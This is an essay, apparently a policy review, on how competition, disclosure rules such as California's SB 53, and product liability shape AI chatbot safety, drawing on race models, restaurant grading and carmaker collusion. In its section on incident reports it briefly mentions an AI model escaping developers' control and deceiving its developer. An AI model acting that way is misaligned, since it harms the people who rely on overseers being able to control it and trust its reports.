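With an 80% share at stake, each firm does better by releasing, whatever the other does. If the rival waits, a firm earns $26 million by releasing and $22.5 million by waiting. If the rival releases, the firm earns $17.5 million by releasing too and $9 million by waiting. Both therefore release, and each earns $5 million less than if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

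With a 65% share, neither firm wants to be the only one to release early. But a firm that expects its rival to release will do so too, because it would make $17.5 million by releasing and $15.8 million by waiting. Releasing together also halves the damage each firm has to pay for. Both would prefer to wait, but fear of missing out can lead both to release. A rumour about a rival's launch might be enough to cause this.

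In the third case, each firm hopes the other will release first, because a rival's launch would show it whether its own product is safe and let it enter without risk. Neither releases, so each earns $6.9 million instead of the $10 million it would earn if both did. Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", but it is insufficient only for the firms' profits. A release would test the products on customers, who might suffer harm that the firms don't pay for. When that harm is large and the two periods matter about equally, society does best in the model if both firms wait.

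Shared flaws can make a race more likely. If one product is safe, the other probably is too, so the firms expect to compete later and gain more from an early lead. Choi and colleagues suggest supporting openly available models to weaken that lead, and giving academic researchers more computing power so they can try different methods. But they doubt these measures would be enough when fear of missing out drives the race, and think direct regulation may be necessary.

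The model fits a dramatic failure better than a gradual one. If a chatbot slowly becomes worse at noticing distress, the fault might not become visible within one period, or ever, so a rival would learn little by watching.

Competition causes early release in this model only when the firms would jointly prefer to wait, which also requires them to pay for enough of the harm to make an early launch risky for them. In the first case, suppose an unsafe product cost a lone firm $50 million instead of $100 million. Together, the two firms would then expect $62.5 million from releasing immediately and $45 million from waiting. A monopolist would release immediately too, and rivals free to coordinate would have no reason to agree on a delay.

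### More rivals, and disasters that hurt every firm

A firm can also cut safety work by moving staff and computing power to faster development. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe.

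When more than a certain number of firms compete, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but when there are few firms it can also reduce the risk, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety.

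A shared danger can also encourage restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose products become dangerous when they get too far ahead of safety research. A disaster would end both firms' profits. If the risk of disaster is low, the firms only race. If it is high, they can hold back without a government order, and racing at full speed is no longer stable. In between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

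Most harm to chatbot users probably belongs in the low-danger case. A bad reply to a suicidal person can be fatal, but it does not put the company's rivals out of business, and they might even gain customers. A shared fear of losing everything therefore gives users in crisis little protection, even if it helps with larger risks.

The models differ on how much one firm can achieve by holding back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a company can convincingly commit to more safety work, its rivals should slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that rivals slow only part of the way, so a rule that binds everyone achieves much more. In Gan's main example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top experts in every field. A common rule would stretch this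 to 69 months. The 18 months is an assumption from a published scenario, so the example illustrates how large the effect could be and is not a forecast.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Safety frameworks are the main way AI companies have tried to commit themselves in advance. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each included a clause about less careful rivals.

Under its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate.

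Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was broader, stating that the company's adoption of its own measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

When OpenAI announced a revised Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

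Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised a policy that had committed it to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that making such commitments alone made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

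The companies argue that a safeguard prevents little harm when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. A careful company that stops may also leave less careful ones to set the pace, and lose the chance to do safety research on the newest models.

Critics worry that standards will slip gradually. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, told Time that without fixed thresholds the danger could build up without any single moment setting off an alarm. The argument about small contributions has a similar weakness. Once one company offers dangerous help, each of the others can truthfully say that its product adds little, yet together they make that help much easier to find. OpenAI's fourth condition would stop it from becoming the least careful company, but would still let it lower its standards towards that company's.

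A conditional promise, "we will wait if you wait," could still be enough to prevent a race in the second case in the table, where each firm is willing to wait if the other does. It would fail in the first case, because a firm that breaks the promise earns $3.5 million more than one that keeps it. The promise also works only if each firm knows how carefully the other is testing, which outsiders can rarely see.

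The existence of these clauses does not show that a company has used one. They mainly cover severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, rather than how a chatbot treats a lonely user. OpenAI's 2025 revision removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and left it to other policies such as the Model Spec. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework five months later, so similar competitive pressure did not push the two companies in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions are starting to turn some of these voluntary commitments into law.

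### Is it legal to slow down together?

During 2026, people at the leading companies increasingly argued that none of them could slow down alone. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In July, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that staff had asked the US government to help prepare for a slowdown. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

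On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing that the industry slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies. They claim the executives made an illegal agreement that would make customers' subscriptions less valuable.

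The subscribers accept that a company may slow down on its own, but they object to firms that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite a July statement in which senior staff acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That phrase could help either side, because it suggests both that rivals wanted to escape competition, which antitrust law exists to protect, and that individual restraint was failing. In the first case in the table, two firms that decide separately both release too early.

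Amodei had expected legal trouble. The essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. The subscribers do not oppose asking for an exemption or lobbying for regulation. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption. Most opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

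Guidance might be enough for sharing test methods or warnings about a newly discovered fault. Agreeing on launch dates is riskier, because it directly limits what customers can buy. A government rule would make a private agreement unnecessary and could add a penalty. In the first case in the table, a fine of more than $8.5 million for early release would make waiting the better choice even for a firm that expected its rival to cheat. In the second case, a fine of about $1.8 million would be enough.

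Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord has no penalties, and Gan describes it as a commitment to four layers of safety controls and audits, with no limit on speed. In Gan's model, such an accord does not slow the race because each company still gains as much as before by going faster. Audits could still improve safety at a given speed, for example by showing that a company had skipped a test.

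OpenAI has called for shared standards that include "when development should slow or stop". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal on 30 November, which The Next Web described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Pachocki suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

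Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But Kaplan argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also argued that it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results and can make it more capable without improving its score. English hospitals may have responded similarly to published death rates, by putting effort into the care that the figures covered.

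Even a perfect measure of ability would not show how a chatbot handles a crisis. A slowdown would help chatbot users only if companies spent the extra time testing for faults that affect users. Rivals can easily check a company's launch date, but not the work it did before launch.

### When carmakers agreed to clean less

In July 2021, the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had colluded to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned their exhaust. Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Colluding against Environmental Regulation*, studied how the companies gained from colluding. The cars needed a tank of fluid to neutralise harmful nitrogen oxides. A bigger tank cleaned more exhaust but cost more and took up boot space. The three companies agreed to keep the tanks small enough to avoid the extra cost and lost boot space, and to refill them at the car's yearly service.

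Buyers could see how much boot space a car had, but not how much it polluted. Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that buyers would have paid €231 to keep the boot space that a properly sized tank would have taken up. The average tank held 16 litres, 13 fewer than the car needed to meet the legal emissions limit. In road tests, diesel cars emitted about three times that limit on average.

Each company could have fitted a small tank without telling the others. Acting together made this safer in three ways:

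- If regulators caught all three, they would share the blame and the damage to their reputations.
- None had much reason to report the others, because each was breaking the rules too.
- A small tank looked less suspicious when competitors' tanks were also small.

Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that collusion lowered the carmakers' expected penalties by at least €69–345 million. Carmakers and buyers both gained, but pollution left society €1.57–5.57 billion worse off overall. How clean the cars would have been without the agreement is less certain. In one of the study's scenarios, the whole industry would have obeyed the law, while in another it would still have broken the law, but by less.

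The carmakers kept a visible quality high by lowering a hidden one. A pact to slow AI could do the opposite, giving subscribers safer but weaker models. A court that considered only what customers received might therefore approve of the small tanks and condemn the slowdown. The European Commission did punish the carmakers, finding for the first time that coordinating to limit technical development broke competition law even without price fixing. That reasoning could also count against a slowdown, which would limit technical development too.

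Chatbot makers could also use a safety agreement to keep one another from doing more, as the carmakers used theirs to stop any of them from fitting a bigger tank. If they all agreed to test crisis handling only with single messages, each would pass, none would look careless beside the others, and nobody would measure what happens 300 messages into a conversation. An agreement that sets a minimum amount of testing is harder to abuse this way if any company may do more and publish the results, because a company with a safer product could then show that the minimum was too low.

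## Can disclosure make competition reward safety?

Disclosure can make competition reward safety if users see a clear safety comparison when they choose a product and companies cannot easily game the score. Current rules for AI companies seldom provide one. The new laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly inform regulators, experts and journalists, and focus more on severe risks than on how a chatbot treats one person in a crisis.

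### Why silence should give a bad product away

In theory, companies should publish even poor safety results when no law requires it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why using the example of a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number of apples and can withhold it, but cannot lie about it because the buyer will eventually open the box. If the seller states no number, a careful buyer assumes the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, even without competitors. Hotz and Xiao credit Paul Milgrom with reaching the same conclusion independently in 1981.

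With several sellers, disclosure starts with the best and spreads down, a process economists call unravelling. Suppose five chatbots would score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a test of crisis handling. If nobody publishes, users assume that each chatbot is average, at 50, so the makers of the two best gain by publishing their scores. Users then expect the other three to average 30, so the maker of the chatbot that scores 50 publishes too. The remaining two average 20, so the maker of the one that scores 30 also publishes. Only the worst chatbot's maker doesn't publish, and users can work out its score from that.

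In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) list the assumptions behind the prediction that companies will voluntarily disclose their quality, and several look doubtful for chatbots. One is that quality can be measured on a single scale, but a chatbot can handle open crises well and scattered hints badly. Another is that companies know the quality of their own products, but many have not tested their chatbots over months of use. A third is that customers want higher quality, but they do not always want a chatbot that disagrees with them.

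Customers also have to be suspicious of silence. If users kept assuming that any silent chatbot would score 50, the makers of the two worst would benefit from staying quiet. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports this mistake in a laboratory game. Players with private information revealed it when it was good and withheld it when it was bad, and many of the other players were not suspicious enough. They made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback, and chatbot users seldom get any feedback on hidden safety.

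In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers*, Fishman and Hagerty (2003) consider markets where some customers cannot understand what a seller discloses. If too few customers can understand it, the seller may not disclose voluntarily. Fishman and Hagerty find that mandatory disclosure then helps the customers who understand it, hurts the seller, and makes no difference to everyone else. Similarly, a longer safety document for a chatbot could help the people who already read such documents without affecting inattentive users.

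### Rivals may prefer not to be compared

Board (2009) shows in *Competition and Disclosure* that competition can discourage firms from revealing their quality, even when revealing it would cost them nothing. If customers learn that two products are almost equally good, the firms must compete mainly on price, so the firm with the slightly worse product may earn more by letting customers underrate it.

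A standard pricing model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose two chatbots cost nothing to supply, and customers differ in how much they will pay for quality. The better chatbot scores 100 on quality. Its rival earns about 2.2 times as much when customers believe it scores 50 as when they know it scores 90, because a lower perceived score lets it sell to people who want something cheap instead of competing with the better chatbot for the same customers. In a market like this, a law that requires disclosure can benefit customers at the firms' expense.

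Guo and Zhao's model in *Voluntary Quality Disclosure and Market Interaction* (2009) also predicts that competing firms disclose less than a monopolist does. Levin, Peck and Ye's (2009) model predicts more disclosure from a cartel than from two competitors, even though a competitor can ignore the business that its good news takes from its rival.

This motive is probably weaker for free chatbots, whose price cannot fall below zero, though rivals could still respond by offering more free messages. Companies may worry more about frightening everyone away. Dranove and Jin use this fear to explain why cigarette makers did not want to discuss long-term harm, even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others.

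### What a safety certificate is worth to a company

A truthful certificate may still not pay for itself. In the full model of Zhang and colleagues, two firms each choose between a basic design and a safer but slower one. As before, v is what the safety gain is worth to a user, ℓ is the cost of slowness, and t is the strength of users' ties to one product, which is lower when rivalry is fiercer. The safer design also costs c more per user to run and a fixed amount F to develop. A firm that chooses it can buy an amount x of certification, which costs kx²/2 and raises the share of users who understand the safety gain from λ₀ to λ₀ + ρx. The firms then set prices.

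Suppose v is $2, ℓ and c are 30 cents each, t and k are 1, ρ is 0.5 and λ₀ is 0.1. All the amounts of money are per user in the whole market. If its rival keeps the basic design, a firm will choose the safer one only when F is no higher than:

kB²/2D − t/2, where B = 3t − c − ℓ + λ₀v and D = 9tk − (ρv)²

Here B is 2.6 and D is 8, which gives 6.76/16 − 0.5, or about −0.08. The firm would lose money on the safer design even if developing it were free, and would need a subsidy of about 8 cents per user to choose it.

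The firm does best by buying enough certification for 26% of users to understand the gain. On average, users then think the safer chatbot is worth 22.5 cents more than the basic one (0.2625 × $2, minus 30 cents for slowness), but it costs 30 cents more to run. Its true advantage to users is $1.70, because it protects people who ignore the certificate as well as those who read it. Society would therefore gain from having one safe firm as long as development cost no more than about 63 cents per user.

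| Users who understand the safety gain without a certificate | Users who understand it after the firm buys certification | Highest development cost a firm would accept | Highest development cost at which one safe firm benefits society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | −$0.08 | $0.63 |
| 50% | 71% | $0.22 | $0.81 |
| 100% | 100% (no certificate needed) | $0.58 | $0.97 |

A firm becomes willing to pay something to develop the safer design once about 21% of users understand safety without a certificate. At 50%, both firms choose the safer design if it costs less than 22 cents to develop. Even when all users understand safety, the amount a firm would pay remains below the full benefit, because competition with a cheaper product stops the safe firm from charging for all of it.

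Companies may not welcome better-informed users. If half of users understand safety, and the safer design costs 20 cents per user in the market to develop, both firms develop it and each earns 30 cents per user, instead of the 50 cents each would have earned if both had kept the basic design. Hotz and Xiao report that a trade body opposed a plan to display restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles. Restaurants there may have made a similar calculation.

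Stronger competition barely changes the first result. If t falls from 5 to 0.5, the highest development cost a firm would accept stays at about −8 cents. When half of users understand safety, the same change raises that limit from about 20 cents to 27. The model therefore explains why a market might reward safety too little, but it does not show that competition makes the problem worse. It also cannot show the effect of adding more firms, because it always has two.

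### Letter grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County tried a simple kind of disclosure in 1998. After a television report showed dirty kitchens on hidden camera, the county told restaurants to display their latest health inspection grade in the window. Some cities within the county adopted the rule later, so restaurants there could at first choose whether to post their grades.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose by about 5% after restaurants began posting their hygiene grades. A restaurant's revenue had not depended on its hygiene score before, but afterwards restaurants with an A earned 5% more than those with a B. Scores improved almost as much where posting was voluntary, though owners there may have expected it to become compulsory. They also found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

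The last result made restaurant grading the standard example of successful disclosure, and nearly 30 places around the world adopted grading after the study came out. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, think the result was mistaken. They found that a large salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by contaminated eggs from one ranch, had hit Southern California a few years before Los Angeles introduced its grades, and that illness was already falling by then. Between 1997 and 1998, the rate of reported salmonella cases fell by 20% in Los Angeles County and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

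Ho and colleagues then applied Jin and Leslie's method to the other Southern California counties, as if those counties had introduced grades when Los Angeles did. None had changed its policy, but the method still produced an estimate that grading had cut hospital admissions by about a quarter, much the same as in Los Angeles.

In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California. They accept that the difference is not significant when they compare Los Angeles only with the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the Los Angeles grades may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Such a spillover could explain part of the 1998 decline, but not the part that came before the grades. The reanalysis does not prove that grades had no effect, either. In the working-paper version, Ho and colleagues say that better methods could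 miss even a substantial benefit, because a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue, so there is still good evidence that diners used the grades. It is less certain that kitchens became cleaner. Jin and Leslie had considered whether inspectors had just become more generous once a grade affected a restaurant's income, but they rejected this explanation mainly because of the reported fall in illness. More generous scoring could also raise a chatbot's published score without changing what happens to its users.

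Where people see a grade also affects how they use it. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, tested this with restaurants whose scores were already public. It reports that showing the scores on Yelp cut people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, compared with higher-scoring ones. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants cut it by a further 9%, and those restaurants became less likely to receive a second alert. For chatbots, the equivalent would be a warning in the app store or on the sign-up page.

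### How a safety score can mislead

An average score can hide how poorly a product serves the people who most need protection. Dranove and Jin describe research on health insurers whose published scores average the opinions of all their members. An insurer can raise its score by improving preventive services, which many members use, while spending little on cancer care, which few need. Similarly, few chatbot users need help in a crisis, so an average score can hide poor crisis handling. A useful rating would score crisis handling separately, or give more weight to failures that do serious harm.

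A company can also choose which scores to publish. Suppose three honest auditors make random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. A company that hires all three and publishes only the highest score will overstate its chatbot's safety by about 8 points on average. Requiring companies to publish every result, or letting someone else choose the auditor, would remove this advantage.

Compulsory disclosure can also discourage companies from testing if testing is optional. Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* shows that firms look harder for risks when they can keep quiet about what they find. Suppose a chatbot maker thinks a test of long conversations is equally likely to go well or badly. A good result would bring in $2 million of business and a bad one would lose $10 million. If the company can keep a bad result secret, the test is worth $1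 million on average. If it has to publish, the test costs it $4 million on average, so it may choose not to test.

This argument leaves out what the company could gain by finding the fault and fixing it. Even so, it is a good reason to require particular tests as well as publication, because a law that requires only publication gives an advantage to the company with the fewest results.

### Who reads what AI companies disclose?

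California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework and reports on their models. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* says these reports summarise a model's abilities, intended uses, risk assessments, outside evaluations and safeguards. Companies can remove trade secrets and security details if they describe what kind of material they removed and keep the full text for five years, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*.

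Other information goes only to the state. Developers send it summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, normally every three months, though they can propose another reasonable schedule (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2027, the state will publish yearly summaries of these incidents, but McGuireWoods (2025) describes the summaries as anonymised and combined. The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

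English patients could look up the death rate of a particular hospital. Californians who read the yearly summary will learn how many incidents the industry reported, but not which chatbot to avoid. The incidents are also unlikely to include most harm to individual users. National Law Review's examples are a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A chatbot that misses signs of depression over several months does not resemble either.

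New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says the law will require large developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Prompt incident reports may help officials respond, but they do not help people choose a chatbot.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit could catch a company that skipped a promised test. But if auditors judge each company only against its own framework, a company that promises little could pass more easily than one that promises a lot. Users could compare the results only if auditors applied the same tests to every product.

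The European Union's AI Act requires chatbots to make clear that users are dealing with an AI. Consumers see this notice directly, but it is the same on every product. It may also do little against sycophancy, judging by Cheng and colleagues' experiments. The more informative technical documents go to regulators and to businesses that build on the models.

Most companies also publish model cards or system cards, which describe how a model works and how it performed in tests. In the documents that Aaronson and Moreno compared, OpenAI discussed emotional dependency and signs of mental illness, and Google described tests of child safety. xAI treated sycophancy mainly as something that makes a model harder to control, while DeepSeek concentrated on technical design. Someone who read all four could learn a lot about each company's priorities but could not rank the chatbots on how they treat a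 distressed teenager.

Independent ratings are the closest equivalent to a grade in a restaurant window. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, gives AI companies letter grades for safety, and Common Sense Media rates the risks that AI products pose to children. Parents can learn little from a company's overall grade about how its chatbot handles a crisis, so a product rating is more useful to them. Academic tests are more specific still. The one that scattered warning signs through an everyday conversation found differences between chatbots large enough to matter to a buyer. But few people read such studies before downloading an app, and companies can change the product the following week.

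The US Federal Trade Commission can demand information that companies would not publish voluntarily. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to tell the Commission how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. Aaronson and Moreno report that OpenAI set up an eight-person council of experts on users' well-being after the inquiry began. If the inquiry prompted this, it changed a company's conduct without giving customers any information.

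| Source | What it reveals | Who is likely to use it | Can users compare chatbots with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks and model reports in public, incidents to the state | Regulators, researchers and journalists | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks in public, incidents to the state | The same | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent audits from 2028 | The same, and perhaps business customers | Only if auditors use common tests |
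| EU AI Act | A notice to users, and technical documents for others | Users see the notice, and experts use the rest | No |
| Model and system cards | Tests that each company chooses | Experts | Seldom |
| Independent ratings | Depends on the rater | Parents, journalists and some other users | Yes, if they are recent and cover the right property |
| FTC orders of 2025 | Companies' answers about children's safety | The Commission | No |

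Documents that consumers never open can still affect competition. A journalist who compares two safety frameworks may find that one company has dropped a test. When discovery is more likely, a company will protect its reputation for a smaller profit. Schools and employers can also read the documents on behalf of the people who will use the product. Their choices protect the general public only if the company gives everyone the same safeguards.

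Publishing a promise also makes it easier to enforce. McGuireWoods notes that California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, including for false or misleading statements, and private lawsuits over safety claims are also possible. But penalties for broken promises may lead companies to promise less, unless the law also sets a minimum.

### Could a company guarantee its chatbot instead?

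Grossman describes a second way for a good seller to stand out when quality is too hard to describe. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but can easily tell when it breaks down. So the seller can promise to pay for breakdowns, and buyers will suspect poor quality if a seller offers less than full cover.

A chatbot maker could try the same thing by promising to compensate users whom its product harms. But Grossman's guarantee covers an event whose probability depends only on the seller's quality. A mental health crisis also depends on the user's illness, family and luck, so the company could dispute the cause of every case. Dranove and Jin observe that hospitals almost never guarantee their care, and patients have trouble judging its quality even afterwards. If only one company made this promise, it might also attract the people most likely to claim compensation. A court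 can make every company pay compensation, whether or not it has promised to.

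## Can liability make up for what users cannot see?

Liability can make a company improve safety features that its users know nothing about, because the company pays for the harm even if no customer foresaw it. But victims have to prove that the product harmed them, which is often hard with chatbots, and a small company may not have the money to pay them.

### When the law makes no difference

*Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010) begins with an idealised market where buyers know the risks and can see how much care a firm takes. Liability has almost no effect on safety in that market, because prices adjust to whatever the liability rule is.

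Suppose the maker of a companion chatbot can choose among three levels of care. The amounts are dollars per user per year.

| Level of care | Cost of care | Average harm | Total | Total if only a tenth of the harm counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 | $10 | $1.00 |
| Basic | $1 | $4 | $5 | $1.40 |
| Full | $5 | $2 | $7 | $5.20 |

If users bear the harm and know about it, they will pay $6 more for a chatbot with basic care than for one without it. Basic care costs $1, so the maker provides it. If the maker has to pay for the harm instead, it provides basic care to save $6 in compensation and raises its price to cover the remaining $4. Either way, it chooses the level of care with the lowest total cost of care and harm. A monopolist and a firm with many rivals make the same choice. Since lawsuits cost money, Daughety and Reinganum conclude that such a market would be better off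 without liability.

Suppose users think the harm is only a tenth as large as it is. They think basic care prevents only 60 cents of harm, so they won't pay $1 for it, and a maker that isn't liable provides no care. Michael Spence showed in 1977 that strict liability solves this problem. A strictly liable maker pays for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't careless, so it compares the true totals of $10, $5 and $7 and chooses basic care, even though its users still underestimate the harm.

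### What a court has to see

Under negligence, the maker pays damages only if it took less care than the law requires. If a court requires basic care, the maker can spend $1 on it or pay $10 in damages, so it complies, provided the court can tell whether it did. A judge can check whether a chatbot offered a helpline number, but would find it much harder to assess whether the company ran enough tests of long conversations. A maker could therefore skimp on care the court cannot observe. Under strict liability, any care that reduces harm also reduces the damages the maker pays.

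The two rules also affect who uses the product. Under negligence, a maker that takes basic care pays no damages, so its price rises by only $1. Users still face $4 of harm but expect only 40 cents of it. Someone who values the chatbot at $3 a year would therefore use it, although it costs them $5. Strict liability would put the whole $5 into the price and discourage that person. If the chatbot is free, strict liability cannot discourage use through the price, though the maker still saves money by preventing harm.

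Polinsky and Rogerson's *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* (1983) finds that negligence can be a better rule than strict liability when firms have a lot of market power. Such firms already charge too much and sell too little, and strict liability would raise their prices further.

Strict liability also requires a defective product, not just an injury, as *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2010) points out. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) explains that a design is essentially defective if the maker could have used a safer one without excessive cost. A chatbot that handles everyone's crises badly has a design problem, so a court would have to decide what a better chatbot would have done. The court may overlook a precaution out of the same ignorance that keeps buyers from valuing it. Comparative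 tests could help, because if a rival chatbot detected warning signs that this one missed, that would be evidence that a safer design was possible.

### Putting a price on the unsafe design

Zhang and colleagues' certification model can show how much liability would be needed. In the earlier example, the safer design cost 30 cents more to run, and its slowness cost users another 30 cents. A firm therefore needed a subsidy of about 8 cents per user to choose it.

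Suppose the law now costs a firm an average of 50 cents for each user of the basic design. The safer design becomes 20 cents cheaper to run than the basic one, so c changes from 0.3 to −0.2 and B rises from 2.6 to 3.1. A firm would then accept a development cost of up to 3.1²/16 − 0.5, or about 10 cents per user. If development costs less than that, both firms choose the safer design.

| Expected liability for each user of the basic design | Highest acceptable development cost if 10% of users understand safety and certificates can inform more | The same if nobody understands and certificates don't help |
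|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$0.08 | −$0.18 |
| $0.50 | $0.10 | −$0.03 |
| $1.00 | $0.31 | $0.14 |

The last column shows why liability does not depend on users' understanding. Liability makes the unsafe product more expensive to supply, and everyone can compare prices. The safer design's extra running cost and the cost of its slowness total 60 cents. Once the expected liability payment exceeds that amount, a firm will spend something on developing the safer design even if no user knows what it does.

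These figures treat liability like a fine. If the money goes to victims instead, users who understand the risk expect some compensation, so they care less about avoiding the harm. If they value the safer design 50 cents less as a result, the 10-cent limit falls to about 5 cents.

A minimum standard would ban the basic design. Each user would gain $2 in safety and lose 60 cents in speed and running costs, a net gain of $1.40. Both firms would have to develop the safer design, so the standard is worthwhile if development costs each of them less than 70 cents per user in the market. A firm would voluntarily spend far less than 70 cents, even when it expects to pay $1 in liability.

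The standard's weakness is that it treats all users alike. If half of them only ask for recipes and gain nothing from the safer design, the average safety benefit falls to $1 and the limit drops from 70 cents to 20 cents. Zhang and colleagues therefore favour standards for particular high-risk uses. This is difficult for a general chatbot, because a person who asks for recipes may also be becoming ill.

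### An experiment with dishonest sellers

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested liability in a laboratory market for a credence good. They put 936 students in groups of four sellers and four customers for 16 rounds. Each customer was equally likely to need a cheap or an expensive treatment, and only the seller knew which. A treatment that worked was worth 10 points to the customer. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and the expensive one 6, so a seller could profit by giving the cheap treatment to someone who needed the expensive one.

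The researchers tested every combination of four conditions. Liability meant that sellers had to provide a treatment that worked. Verifiability meant that customers could see which treatment they had received, so sellers could not charge for a different one. Reputation let customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before. Competition let customers compare all four sellers' prices and choose a seller, instead of facing one at random.

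| Conditions in force | How often customers bought | How often those who needed the expensive treatment got the cheap one | Share of possible gains from trade achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Competition and reputation | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 84% |
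| Liability and competition | 99% | Impossible | 92% |

Without liability, competition lowered the average price from 7.1 points to 5.4 and led more people to buy, but it did not make sellers more honest. The rise in undertreatment from 53% to 73% could be due to chance. With liability, competition also lowered prices, and customers kept most of the gains.

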